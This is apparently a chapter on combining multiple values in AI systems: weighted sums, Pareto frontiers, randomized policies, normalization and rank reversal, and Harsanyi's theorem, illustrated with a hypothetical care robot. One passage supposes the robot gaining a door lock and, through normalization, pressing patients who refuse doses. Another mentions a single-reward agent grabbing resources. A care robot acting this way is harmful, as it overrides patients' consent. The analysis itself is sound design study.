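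Hu and colleagues found the exact condition under which weighted sums reach the whole frontier when q = 1. The condition is that the signs of some predictions can be reversed so that no two predictions are negatively correlated. The example fails this condition because reversing one prediction changes the sign of two correlations and leaves the third negative. They prove that the condition is always sufficient. Their general proof that it is necessary relies on two technical assumptions about the frontier, which they can drop when there are three tasks. For q = k − 1, a similar condition applies to the inverse of the table of products between the predictions.

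These conditions become very hard to meet as tasks are added. If the sign of each correlation were an independent coin toss, the condition for q = 1 would hold with probability 1/2 for three tasks, 1/64 for five and about 1 in 69 billion for ten. Hu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a more careful model, in which the probability is 2 raised to a negative power whose size grows with the square of k. They say that the conditions do not hold in general in practice.

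Weighted sums tend to miss the balanced compromises. With q = 1, for each task, some choice of weights reaches the model that is best at that task. Hu and colleagues also tested this on data from robot arms, where three tasks that violate the condition had to share one number. They trained 100,000 models with random task weights, and the results clustered where the model does well on one or two tasks. Two algorithms that don't rely on fixed weights found models that balance the three tasks more evenly.

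The result covers only linear models with a shared input, and only the cases q = 1 and q = k − 1. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers found well-tuned weighted sums to be as good as specialized methods or better when training modern neural networks. This may be because large models have enough capacity for all their tasks.

That would help where values compete only for a model's capacity, because a larger model can be more accurate and more fluent at once. But the care robot's values conflict over which action to take. When a patient refuses a dose, the robot either gives it or doesn't, however large its model is. A larger model might find a better option, such as a kinder way to explain what the medicine is for, and this could soften the conflict. The theorem doesn't imply that the conflict would disappear.

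### Tossing a coin

A good reply to this argument starts with the mixture of A and B, which was only a device in the proof but which the robot could actually use. For each patient, it could toss a fair coin and follow A on heads and B on tails, giving expected scores of (0.75, 0.5). This equals C on compliance and beats it on autonomy. A coin that picks A 55 percent of the time gives (0.775, 0.45), which beats C on both.

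On this view, a weighted sum should reject C. C looked like a sensible compromise only because nobody had considered lotteries, and once they are allowed, one of them dominates it. Allowing every lottery makes the set of expected scores convex, because a lottery between two options can land anywhere on the straight line between them. Every Pareto-optimal point in that set then maximizes the weighted sum under some weights. Hu and colleagues propose this remedy for the problem they describe. Their randomized network uses one model with probability t and another with probability 1 − t, so its expected error on each task is the corresponding weighted average of the two models' errors.

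In reinforcement learning, the robot doesn't even need a special coin. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning: Convexity, Stationarity and Pareto Optimality*, challenged the belief, which they describe as more than a decade old, that the range of scores in such problems has an irregular shape. They proved that it is convex under the following assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the rewards are bounded.
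- The process goes on forever, and later rewards count for less by a constant discount factor between 0 and 1.
- The policy may choose its actions at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state.
- What counts is the expected sum of the discounted rewards.

Every Pareto-optimal policy is therefore optimal under some set of weights. To see why the range is convex, we can describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies satisfy linear equations, so the average of two valid sets of frequencies is also valid, and some policy of the permitted kind produces it. Expected scores are weighted sums of the frequencies, so this policy's expected scores are the average of the two original policies' scores.

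This result is strong because many standard training problems fit its assumptions at least roughly. A critic who cites a dent among the deterministic policies as evidence that weighted sums are inadequate therefore also has to explain what is wrong with randomizing.

### The only weights that allow the mixture

One problem is that no weight gives the coin a higher total than both A and B. A and B have equal totals only when w is exactly two thirds. At that weight, A, B and every lottery between them total 0.667, so tossing a fair coin scores the same as denying every patient any say. At w = 0.66 the robot always chooses B, and at w = 0.67 it always chooses A.

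Lu, Herman and Yu acknowledge that, under their assumptions, the option set has flat sides and almost all weights select one of its corners, where the policy doesn't need to randomize. Most Pareto-optimal policies do randomize. They lie on the flat sides between the corners, and only weights that exactly match a side's slope can select them. A tiny error in the weights selects a corner instead. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but they give every policy on that side the same score, so a training algorithm may return any of them.

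Lu, Herman and Yu therefore add a bonus for randomness to the objective, equal to the entropy of the policy's choices multiplied by a number α. This bends the flat sides outward, so that each set of positive weights has one best result and a small change in the weights changes that result only slightly.

For a robot that can choose only A or B, the effect is easy to calculate. The best odds of A against B are

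exp((1.5w − 1)/α)

Suppose the designer wants the probability of A to be between 40 and 60 percent. With α = 0.1, w must be within 0.027 of two thirds. With α = 0.001, it must be within 0.00027. A small α keeps the objective close to the original values but requires extremely precise weights, while a large α rewards the robot for being unpredictable, which the designer didn't ask for. Lu, Herman and Yu saw this tension when they trained a simulated hopping robot. Stronger bonuses made training faster and more stable, but the strongest one they tried lowered the final performance.

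The bonus works like the penalty for leaving the starting behaviour, with 1/α in place of η. A mixture that appears under weak optimization therefore disappears under strong optimization unless the weights are exactly right.

### Averages and single cases

Suppose the designer solves this problem and the robot tosses a fair coin for each patient. Out of 1,000 patients, about 500 get every dose whether they want it or not, and about 500 can refuse any dose without further discussion. None of them gets the treatment the nurse would have chosen. The scores of (0.75, 0.5) are averages over the group and don't describe any individual patient.

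Whether the coin is better than C depends on whether the designer averages across patients before or after applying the square-root score for autonomy. The coin and C are equal on compliance. If the designer scores each patient and then averages, the coin scores 0.5, since half the patients have 0 and half have 1. C scores 0.63, so it dominates the coin. If the designer averages the patients' autonomy first and then takes the square root, the coin scores 0.71 and dominates C.

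In reinforcement learning, the first order, applying a non-linear formula to each run's rewards before averaging over runs, is called the expected scalarized return. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2023) studies it. In *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) go further and compare policies by the whole distribution of their results. They argue that expected scores leave out preferences that are especially important in settings such as autonomous driving. A policy that drives moderately carefully on every trip may have the same averages as one that alternates between extreme caution and recklessness, but passengers would prefer one to the other.

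For some values, only the average matters. A delivery company that wants to save both fuel and time can send half its vans by a fast route and half by an economical one, and its fuel bill depends only on the total fuel used. If customers care only about average delivery time, the company loses nothing by randomizing between the routes, and the reply succeeds completely.

Consent is different because respecting one patient's refusal doesn't make up for overriding another's. A hospital might require that every patient receive at least 0.7 of the treatment and keep at least 0.3 of their autonomy. C meets this requirement for every patient, while the coin meets it for none, even though its averages are well above both limits.

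The robot could also toss the coin before each dose instead of once per patient, which is closer to the policies that Lu, Herman and Yu have in mind. Over 100 doses, a patient would then be free to refuse about 50, and rarely fewer than 40 or more than 60. This improves on a single toss by removing most of the inequality between patients. It works if autonomy adds up from dose to dose, as the weighted sum assumes. A patient might well disagree with that assumption, because being able to refuse only when a coin lands the right way gives them little say in their own treatment.

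People accept lotteries when a good can't be divided, such as when two patients have an equal claim to one kidney. Chance is fair in such cases because no compromise is available. But the robot can compromise, and flipping a coin instead would produce one of two outcomes that the nurse had reason to reject.

Some decisions are also made only once. A parliament that adopts a single regulation for a whole country, or a system that takes an irreversible step, gets one draw from the lottery and must keep the result, so an expected autonomy score of 0.5 means a 50% chance of no autonomy.

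## Theory: how the scale of each value changes what its weight means

Until now, both of the care robot's scores have run from 0 to 1. Suppose a programmer starts recording compliance as a percentage, so that plan A scores 100 and plan B scores 50, and changes nothing else. With weights of 0.6 on compliance and 0.4 on autonomy, B used to beat A 0.70 to 0.60. Now A wins 60 to 30.4, and the patient can no longer refuse a dose.

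Multiplying a value's scores by a constant k has the same effect as multiplying its weight by k:

w·(k·v) = (k·w)·v

The switch to percentages therefore had the same effect as multiplying the weight on compliance by 100, and the programmer would have to divide 0.6 by 100 to get the old ranking back. Moving the scale's zero point by adding a constant to every score wouldn't change the ranking, because every option's total would rise by the same amount.

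Weights of 0.6 for compliance and 0.4 for autonomy don't reveal a system's priorities unless the units are known. On the original scales, these weights make one unit of compliance worth 1.5 units of autonomy. If compliance is converted to a percentage and the weights stay the same, one percentage point is worth 1.5 units of autonomy, which is more than any plan offers.

### Importance and exchange rates

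In a weighted sum, a weight can only set an exchange rate between units. People often use weights to mean importance instead, as when they say that safety matters twice as much as comfort without specifying how much safety or how much comfort.

*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) discusses the claim that saving lives is ten times as important as saving money. Critics call the factor of ten arbitrary because the claim gives no amounts. Monat speculates that the speaker unconsciously has amounts in mind, perhaps 1 to 1,000 lives and $10,000 to $100,000. But if a designer scores both values from 0 to 1 over those ranges, weights of 10 and 1 make one life equivalent to about $900. If the speaker was instead thinking of 1 to 10 lives, the same weights make one life equivalent to $100,000. The speaker probably didn't mean either figure.

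Monat also describes a dispute about choosing between bridge designs. Other researchers had argued that safety becomes unimportant to the choice as the designs exceed the safety standard by wider margins. Monat replies that safety is still vital to the person choosing, and only the small differences in safety have become unimportant. The disagreement is partly about whether "weight" means the importance of having a safe bridge, or the amount of money worth paying for a little more safety, which is all that has fallen.

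### A reckless car and a parked car

Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) describe two failures that can occur when a designer adds ethical terms to a system's main goal. The main goal can outweigh the ethical terms so much that they hardly affect what the system does. If the ethical terms outweigh the goal instead, a self-driving car, for example, might never start, because any journey carries some risk.

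To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a car scores one point per kilometre and loses K points if it injures someone. In a quarter of an hour it can drive 10 km carefully, with a one-in-a-million risk of injury, or 11 km recklessly, with a risk of one in 10,000. It can also stay parked. The expected totals are:

| K | Careful | Reckless | Parked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.999 | 10.9 | 0 |
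| 100,000 | 9.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 100,000,000 | −90 | −9,989 | 0 |

Any K between about 10,000 and 10 million makes the car drive carefully, but only when distance is measured in kilometres. If a colleague later records distance in metres and leaves K at 100,000, careful driving scores 9,999.9 and reckless driving scores 10,990, so the car drives recklessly.

### Three ways to normalize

Designers usually deal with mismatched units by normalizing, which means rescaling each value's scores to make them comparable. Write v(x) for the score of option x on some value. The usual formulas are:

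Range: (v(x) − min) / (max − min)

Spread: (v(x) − mean) / σ

Fixed reference points: (v(x) − L) / (H − L)

The minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation σ are calculated from the scores of the available options. L and H are levels chosen in advance to count as 0 and 1.

Each formula divides the scores by some number D, so normalizing is another way of changing the weights. After normalization, one original unit of value 1 is worth

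(w1/D1) / (w2/D2)

original units of value 2. The methods differ in what they divide by, and each choice carries an assumption about what matters.

| Method | Divisor D | Assumption behind equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Best score minus worst score | The step from the worst option to the best matters equally on every value |
| Spread | Standard deviation of the scores | A typical difference between options matters equally on every value |
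| Fixed reference points | H − L | The step from L to H matters equally on every value |

Normalizing by range and normalizing by spread can give values considerably different relative weights. Suppose a robot has ten plans. Five score 0 on compliance and five score 0.5. Nine score 0.5 on autonomy and one scores 0. Suppose also that the two values have equal weights. Both have a range of 0.5, so range normalization trades them one for one. The standard deviations are 0.25 for compliance and 0.15 for autonomy, so spread normalization makes a unit of autonomy worth 1.67 units of compliance. Autonomy counts for more only because most of the plans happen to have the same amount of it.

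### Local and global scales

Monat calls a scale local if the options at hand set its ends, so that the best of them scores 10 and the worst scores 0. On a global scale, the ends come from the decision-maker's experience, aspirations or imagination, and real options usually fall in between. Range normalization produces local scales, and fixed reference points produce global ones.

His main example is a buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 and the other three attributes 0.1 each.

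| | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price (dollars) | 16,100 | 16,000 | 15,900 |
| Miles per gallon | 26 | 23 | 22 |
| Performance (0–10) | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Style (0–10) | 7 | 5 | 4 |

On local scales, the Cavalier wins with 7.0 points, against 4.1 for the Saturn and 3.0 for the Accord. The $200 between the cheapest and most expensive cars fills the whole price scale, so saving it earns 7 points, while being best at everything else earns 3. Monat thinks no reasonable person would buy the Cavalier here. Dividing by the spread doesn't change the winner, because the spread of the prices is tiny too.

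Now suppose the buyer considers $12,000 an excellent price and $20,000 a terrible one, and considers 35 miles per gallon excellent and 12 terrible. Performance and style already have global scales. With the original weights, the Accord scores 5.5, the Saturn 5.0 and the Cavalier 4.9.

A buyer could also keep the local scales and correct the weights by multiplying each one by r/R, where r is the local range and R is the global range. For price, r/R is 200/8,000. Monat calculates that, after rescaling the weights to add up to 1, the weight on price should fall from 0.7 to about 0.18. With exact corrections, local and global scales give the same ranking, so global scales are better only if people use them more accurately than they correct weights. Monat argues that people find it easier to name an excellent and a terrible price than to revise their weights for every new set of options, and that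 they usually revise too little.

Monat tested this on 42 graduate students and staff at his institute with the same three cars at higher prices. With global scales, everyone ranked the Accord first and the Saturn above the Cavalier. With local scales and weights chosen for the actual ranges, six people put the Cavalier above the Saturn, although it was only $100 cheaper and no better at anything else. Monat deliberately chose cases where local scales were likely to go wrong. In a similar test with electric guitars, the two methods did about equally well.

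Setting a global scale also takes judgment. The participants' idea of a terrible price ranged from $22,000 to $60,000. On a scale from $18,000 to $31,000, a saving of $1,000 is worth 0.77 points out of 10. If the scale runs up to $60,000 instead, the same saving is worth only 0.24 points, so two buyers with the same weight on price can differ by a factor of three in what they would pay for a better car. On a very wide scale, a value has almost no effect on the total. Monat mentions a price scale for a dozen eggs that runs from $0 to $10 trillion, on which all real prices score practically the same.

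### A losing option that changes the winner

With local scales, adding an option that nobody would choose can change which of the others wins. Suppose we give two values weights of 1, normalize them by range, and start with the options P, Q and R. We then add S, which is worse than P on both values.

| Option | Value 1 | Value 2 | Total without S | Total with S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 12 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
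| Q | 5 | 14 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| R | 2 | 15 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| S | 3 | 3 | – | 0.17 |

Without S, scores have a range of 6 on value 1 and 3 on value 2, so one unit of value 1 is worth half a unit of value 2. Adding S widens the range on value 2 to 12, so one unit of value 1 is then worth two units of value 2. Moving from Q to P gains 3 units of value 1 and loses 2 units of value 2, which raises the weighted sum only if one unit of value 1 is worth more than two thirds of a unit of value 2. Q therefore scores higher than P until S is added, when the order reverses. Normalizing by standard deviation gives the same reversal, with exchange rates of about 0.51 before S is added and 2.07 after.

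Decision analysts call this a rank reversal. Edalatpanah (2026), in *PEJWAK*, compares several scoring methods on a supplier-selection problem and identifies normalization as the reason that changing the set of options can reverse rankings. If a designer fixes the ends of every scale in advance, adding an option doesn't change the other options' scores, so it can't reverse their order.

Researchers disagree about whether these reversals are errors. According to *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025), the systematic study of them began when Belton and Gear found that adding a dominated or nearly identical option could change the ranking in the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a method that derives scores and weights from pairwise comparisons. Saaty and Vargas replied that a new option can legitimately change the context of a decision. *Closing a 17-Year Gap* (2025) reports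 Wang and Triantaphyllou's opposing view that a reliable method should not produce reversals.

Saaty and Vargas have a point if the new option carries information. Someone who has only seen scores of 12 to 15 on value 2 may think 12 is poor, and learn from S that 12 is rather good. But range normalization changes the exchange rate even if everyone already knew that scores as low as 3 were possible. It also lets anyone who prefers P get P chosen simply by adding S to the list.

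### Systems that add to their own options

The care robot's ranking can reverse without anyone intending it. Suppose the robot normalizes by range, weights compliance at 0.45 and autonomy at 0.55, and can choose only between B, which accepts a refusal, and C, which persuades the patient first. B wins by 0.55 to 0.45. The robot then gains control of the lock on the patient's door. Locking the patient in would score 0.5 on compliance and 0 on autonomy, which is no better than B or C on either value, so the robot never does it. But the new option widens the autonomy range from 0.6 to 1, which shrinks the normalized difference in autonomy between B and C. C now wins by 0.67 to 0.55, and the robot starts pressing patients who refuse.

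A tester who looked only for misuse of the lock would find none. But the exchange rate has risen from about 2 units of autonomy per unit of compliance to about 3.3, because the robot gained an ability it doesn't use.

A wider search has a similar effect. In the earlier example of investment plans, profit had a heavy tail, and the most profitable plan nearly always won when there were a million to choose from. Suppose the designer normalizes both values by range and keeps the weights of 0.1 on profit and 0.9 on fairness. Profit typically ranges from 1 to about 10 with 100 plans, and from 1 to about 1,000 with a million, while the fairness range only roughly doubles. One unit of profit is therefore worth about fifty times less fairness in the larger search. Normalizing stops profit from overwhelming fairness, but it also makes a rise in profit from 10 to 100 count for less than a tenth of a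 standard deviation of fairness. The designer didn't choose that rate, and it would change again if more computing power allowed a larger search.

The option set also changes during training if the designer normalizes rewards over the answers that the model currently produces. As the model learns, the range and spread of those answers' rewards shift, which changes the exchange rate between values.

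### The same problem between moral theories

Philosophers have studied a closely related problem about what someone should do if they don't know which moral theory is correct. One proposal is to score each option according to each theory, multiply each score by the person's credence (degree of belief) in that theory, and add up the results. This is a weighted sum with credences as weights, and the theories' scores have no common unit.

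*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, and average utilitarianism, which ranks them by the average. If the two theories' units are matched in a world with one person, total utilitarianism decides almost every real choice that affects population, because its stakes grow with the number of people. If the units are matched in a world with 10^100 people, average utilitarianism decides almost everything. The choice of units can therefore make either theory override the other, just as it determined whether the car drove recklessly or stayed parked.

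Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that range normalization violates their principle of equal say, which holds that theories with equal credence should have equal influence. Suppose someone has 99 percent credence in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1 percent credence in a theory that forbids all lying. The second theory sorts almost all options into two groups, so the difference between lying and not lying spans its full range. After range normalization, a lie is so bad that the person may not lie to a murderer to save their own family, even if their credence in the second theory is one in 100 million.

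Instead, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose to give every theory the same variance, the square of the standard deviation. One of their arguments is geometric. If there are n options, a theory's scores p1 to pn are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. A theory that scores all options equally has no influence on the choice, and such theories form a straight line. They measure a theory's influence by its distance from that line, which is

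√[(p1 − m)² + ... + (pn − m)²] = σ·√n

where m is the mean score. Equal influence then means equal standard deviations. The result depends on how one measures distance. If only the largest difference on any single option counts, the same argument supports range normalization. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer ordinary distance because it treats all directions alike, but they concede that this argument alone doesn't settle the matter.

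Their other argument uses the idea of voting power. Suppose someone's credence in a theory rises very slightly. If two options' scores under the theory differ by d, the chance that the rise changes the choice between them is proportional to d. If the choice changes, the gain according to the theory is d, so the expected gain is proportional to d². The average of d² over all pairs of options is proportional to the variance of the theory's scores. The argument assumes the person has no prior reason to expect some options to win more often than others.

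Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that a government could use the method to combine goods such as well-being and the environment. But equal influence is harder to justify for values than for theories, because a designer may have no reason to want comfort and honesty to affect decisions equally.

Anyone who normalizes by variance also has to decide which options the variance should cover. If it covers only those in the current decision, preferences can form a cycle. With two options, normalization makes every theory's preference between them equally strong, so the option favoured by theories with more total credence wins. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that three theories with credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 can lead a person to choose B over A, C over B, and A over C.

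Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, finds another problem with this version. Suppose a person gives two theories equal credence and expects a new argument to raise their credence in one of them to 0.6, without knowing which. They will then choose between an option that scores 5 on the favoured theory and 1 on the other, and an option that scores 4 on both. Normalization erases the sizes of these differences, so the person follows the favoured theory and takes the first option. Whichever theory is true, the argument has a 0.6 chance of favouring it, so this plan has an expected score of 0.6·5 + 0.4·1 = 3.4. Always taking the second option would score 4, so the person's plan is worse according to both theories.

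Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to normalize over all the decisions a person might face, which allows some decisions to have higher stakes for one theory than for another. But total utilitarianism has no upper or lower limit on value, so its variance over all possible options may be undefined. They respond by weighting the options by the person's fundamental priors, the probabilities they held before seeing any evidence. Gustafsson calls this ad hoc and sees no reason why a person's duty today should depend on past priors.

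This objection has less force against a designed system, because its designer can specify a fixed set of reference options and publish it. The exchange rate then depends on the contents of that set as much as on the formula. Even listing an option twice can change which option wins. Suppose the options are X = (1, 0), Y = (0, 1) and Z = (0, 0), with weights of 0.51 and 0.49. Dividing each value by its standard deviation puts X first. If X is listed twice, the standard deviation of the first value grows and that of the second shrinks, so Y wins.

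*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about work with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, reports that any normalization that leads to Pareto-optimal outcomes without letting one theory dictate them can be affected by irrelevant options. Any such normalization is also vulnerable to lying about the scores.

### Tying a weight to its scale

A weight keeps its meaning if the value's scale is defined by levels that people can describe without looking at the current options. For the care robot, an autonomy score of 0 could mean that the patient gets every dose regardless of their wishes, and a score of 1 that the robot accepts every refusal. Compliance could run from no doses taken to all of them. The designer can then ask a nurse whether going from no doses to all of them is worth 1.5 times as much as giving the patient full say instead of none.

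The two reference levels don't have to be extremes. Monat cites analysts who gave a "neutral" level 0 points and a "good" level 100, and let options score below 0 or above 100. If the robot gains an ability that would leave the patient with less autonomy than under plan A, the designer can give the use of that ability a negative autonomy score without changing any other scores.

Tarsney's *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* takes a similar approach to moral theories. He proposes to compare theories only within groups that share principles strong enough to provide a common basis. The unit then depends on the content of the theories instead of the statistics of their scores.

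Scales sometimes need to change. In 1973, a colleague of Monat's considered 15 cents an excellent price for a gallon of gasoline and 40 cents a terrible one. By 2009 the figures were $1.25 and $4.00. The range had become eleven times as wide, so with the same weight each cent counted for one eleventh as much. After years of inflation, that may be roughly what the colleague wants. To keep the old exchange rate, a designer has to increase the weight by the same factor as the range. In the example with P, Q and R, adding S makes the range of value 2 four times as wide. Raising the weight of value 2 from 1 to 4 gives P and R 4.00 points each and Q 4.17, so Q wins, as it did before S was added.

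## Theory: the case for weighted sums and the rules proposed in their place

A system can rank its options by a single number without using a weighted sum. The care robot, for example, could multiply each plan's compliance and autonomy scores, or take the lower of the two, and choose the plan with the highest result. Arguments for using a single number therefore don't by themselves justify adding up values, nor do flaws in weighted sums by themselves count against using a single number.

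This distinction matters in a dispute about reinforcement learning. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued that maximizing reward could account for intelligence and its associated abilities. By reward they meant a single number that the agent receives at each step, which they said could represent a weighted combination of objectives. They considered methods that keep objectives separate to be solutions to special cases. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied that having only one reward is the special case.

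Vamplew and colleagues' main theoretical objection is that options in a dent of the frontier do not score highest under any linear weighting. They also argue that an agent that learns about each reward separately can adapt quickly when people's priorities change, and can report which trade-off it made. Finally, they think pursuing one simple reward without limit is dangerous. Silver and colleagues imagined an agent that is rewarded for each round pebble it collects and, to collect more, learns to use tools, persuade people to help and build a company. Vamplew and colleagues found this strikingly similar to a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent uses up all available resources to make paperclips.

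The argument about dents applies only to linear totals. A designer who wants the robot to choose plan C can give it a reward of 1 for C and 0 for A and B. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows more generally that for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some reward makes that policy the best one. But the designer has to know the right policy beforehand. Training also rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward should rank the other policies correctly too.

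Suppose a rule ranks all policies by their expected totals on several rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that if a single reward produces the same ranking and depends, as is usual, only on the current state and action, then a weighted sum of the original rewards produces that ranking too. A designer therefore can't use one such reward to rank policies by their lowest total, except in trivial cases where the same total is always the lowest. If an agent can earn one point on either of two values at each step, it has to know which total is behind to keep the lower one high, but a reward based only on the current state doesn't depend on that. Designers can often get around this by including the running totals in the state.

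*Reward is enough* is mainly about where intelligence comes from. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, 2022) distinguishes its claim from Sutton's older hypothesis that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing the expected sum of a single reward. Someone could believe that a single reward can produce intelligence and still doubt that it can express everything people want. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) supports that doubt with examples of tasks that no reward of the usual kind can express. It also gives efficient algorithms for constructing a suitable reward where one exists.

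### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding comes from welfare economics. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, asked how to rank options that affect several people, and proved that under certain premises the ranking must follow a weighted sum of their utilities. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, applies the theorem to the competing objectives of a single agent. With values in place of people, the premises are:

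- On each value taken alone, the ranking of lotteries over outcomes obeys expected utility theory.
- The overall ranking of lotteries obeys expected utility theory too.
- If two lotteries are equally good on every value, they are equally good overall.

Expected utility theory requires a ranking of lotteries to be complete and consistent. Adding the same chance of a third outcome to two lotteries must not reverse their order, and no outcome may be so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. If a ranking meets these conditions, we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the higher-ranked lottery always has the higher average utility.

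According to the theorem, the overall utility is then

U = c + w1·u1 + w2·u2 + ... + wn·un

where u1 to un are the utilities on the separate values and c is a constant. The weights are all positive if we also assume that an improvement on one value, with no loss on the others, is an improvement overall.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a short proof, which we can adapt to the care robot. Compare two tosses of a fair coin. In the first, the patient gets full compliance and full autonomy on heads, and neither on tails. In the second, the patient gets only compliance on heads and only autonomy on tails. Both tosses offer an even chance of 1 or 0 on compliance, and the same on autonomy. They are equally good on each value, so by the third premise they are equally good overall:

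½·U(1, 1) + ½·U(0, 0) = ½·U(1, 0) + ½·U(0, 1)

If we set U(0, 0) to zero, U(1, 1) is the sum of U(1, 0) and U(0, 1). The same steps work for other levels of compliance and autonomy, so the overall utility is always one term for compliance plus one for autonomy. The compliance term must rank lotteries over compliance the same way the compliance utility does, so it is a multiple of that utility, and the multiple is the weight. The proof assumes that every combination of levels is possible. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention harder proofs that don't need this assumption, but without it the weights may not be unique.

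Harsanyi's theorem requires a sum of utilities, and each utility may be a curved function of the underlying quantity, with a shape that depends on attitudes to risk. Suppose a nurse considers a guaranteed autonomy score of 0.25 as good as a coin toss between 0 and 1. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, a score of 0.25 then has a utility of 0.5, which fits a square-root curve. With that curve, some weights put C first, as the section on dents showed. The theorem therefore gives no support to a designer who adds up raw hours or percentages.

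*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) applies curves of this kind to language models. The goal is an answer that is good on every property, meaning better than a reference answer. Suppose one answer has a 70 percent chance of being good on helpfulness and a 70 percent chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 98 and 20 percent. The usual raw rewards are log odds, and adding them gives 1.7 for the balanced answer and 2.5 for the lopsided one. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities instead gives −0.7 and −1.6, so the balanced answer scores higher.

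### Objections to the theorem

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a comment on Harsanyi's paper, attacked the premise that the overall ranking obeys expected utility theory. Suppose two people have equal claims to something that can't be divided. Giving it to one is as good as giving it to the other, so under expected utility theory, tossing a coin for it is no better than giving it to the first person. Many people would say the toss is better because it gives both a chance.

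One reply is that someone who values the toss for its fairness would have to toss again after every result, forever. Harsanyi also asked why an official lottery should be fairer than the lottery of birth, which already distributed advantages at random. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, answer that once the loser has had a fair chance, the claims are no longer equal, so there is no reason to toss again. This answer is coherent, but it requires the decision-maker to remember past chances.

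Diamond's objection has little force when the "individuals" are one agent's values, because it isn't unfair to a value such as autonomy if it has no chance of taking priority. The objection does apply when a system distributes something among many patients.

Sen and Weymark accept the theorem but deny that it supports total utilitarianism. Suppose two people can have 5 units of well-being each, or one can have 10 and the other none. If utility equals well-being, both outcomes have a total utility of 10. If utility is the square root of well-being, the equal outcome has the higher total, about 4.5 compared with 3.2. Both views fit the theorem, so it can't establish that outcomes should be ranked by total well-being.

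Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen on this point but think the theorem still matters because it ties attitudes to inequality to attitudes to risk. Greaves defends Harsanyi more fully in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, arguing that "amount of well-being" had no precise meaning before decision theory supplied one, so Harsanyi was free to use the utility scale. "Twice the size" is similarly unclear for a box, since it can refer to its side length or its volume. Broome and Risse offer another defence of Harsanyi. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) concedes that their defence rightly identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he does not think it rescues the argument.

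Under Harsanyi's premises, a designer can't choose how a robot trades off values without also choosing how it handles risk. A square-root curve for autonomy protects the patient's last bit of autonomy from being traded for gains in compliance. The same curve makes the robot prefer a guaranteed autonomy score of 0.3 to an even chance of 0 or 1, even if the designer wanted only the protection.

For values, the third premise fails most often. In *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), a standard text on decision analysis, Keeney and Raiffa turn it into a condition that an analyst can check by asking questions. Two values are additively independent if the ranking of lotteries depends only on the chances for each value separately. The two coin tosses in the proof test this condition. A nurse who thinks it is terrible for a patient to have neither treatment nor a say will prefer the toss that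 always provides one of them. No sum of separate utilities can represent that preference, whatever the shape of the utility curves.

Keeney and Raiffa also describe a weaker condition, under which the ranking of lotteries over compliance is the same at every fixed level of autonomy, and vice versa. The utility of two values then has the form

U = k1·u1 + k2·u2 + k3·u1·u2

If u1, u2 and U all run from 0 to 1, the three constants add up to 1. For the nurse, k1 and k2 might each be 0.7, which would make k3 −0.4. The toss between both and neither then has an expected utility of 0.5, and the toss between one and the other has 0.7. A positive k3 fits values that are worth more together than separately, and U is a weighted sum only when k3 = 0.

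When outcomes are certain and three or more values matter, the main condition for additive scoring is that the trade-off between any two values doesn't depend on the levels of the others. This condition can also fail, as how much comfort a passenger would give up for a faster journey may well depend on how dangerous the road is.

Pitis found a problem that arises even when Harsanyi's premises hold. Suppose an agent chooses every day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, but the value of play halves with each day of delay. A day of work is worth 0.3 and loses only a tenth of its value with each day. The totals, as the agent calculates them on the first day, are:

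| Plan | Total |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays on the first day and plans to work from then on. The next day it faces the same table, so it plays again, and it ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans. Pitis proves that when values may lose weight over time at different rates, no overall ranking can satisfy Harsanyi's premises and also stay consistent from one day to the next. To keep to its plan, the agent has to remember how much time has passed and change the exchange rate between work and play every day. On the second day it would multiply the weight on play by 0.5 and the weight on work by 0.9, and it would then go to work.

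Some writers on AI also use Harsanyi's theorem to argue that a system should combine the preferences of many people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects this on practical, political and foundational grounds, and criticizes expected utility theory itself.

### Values without an exchange rate

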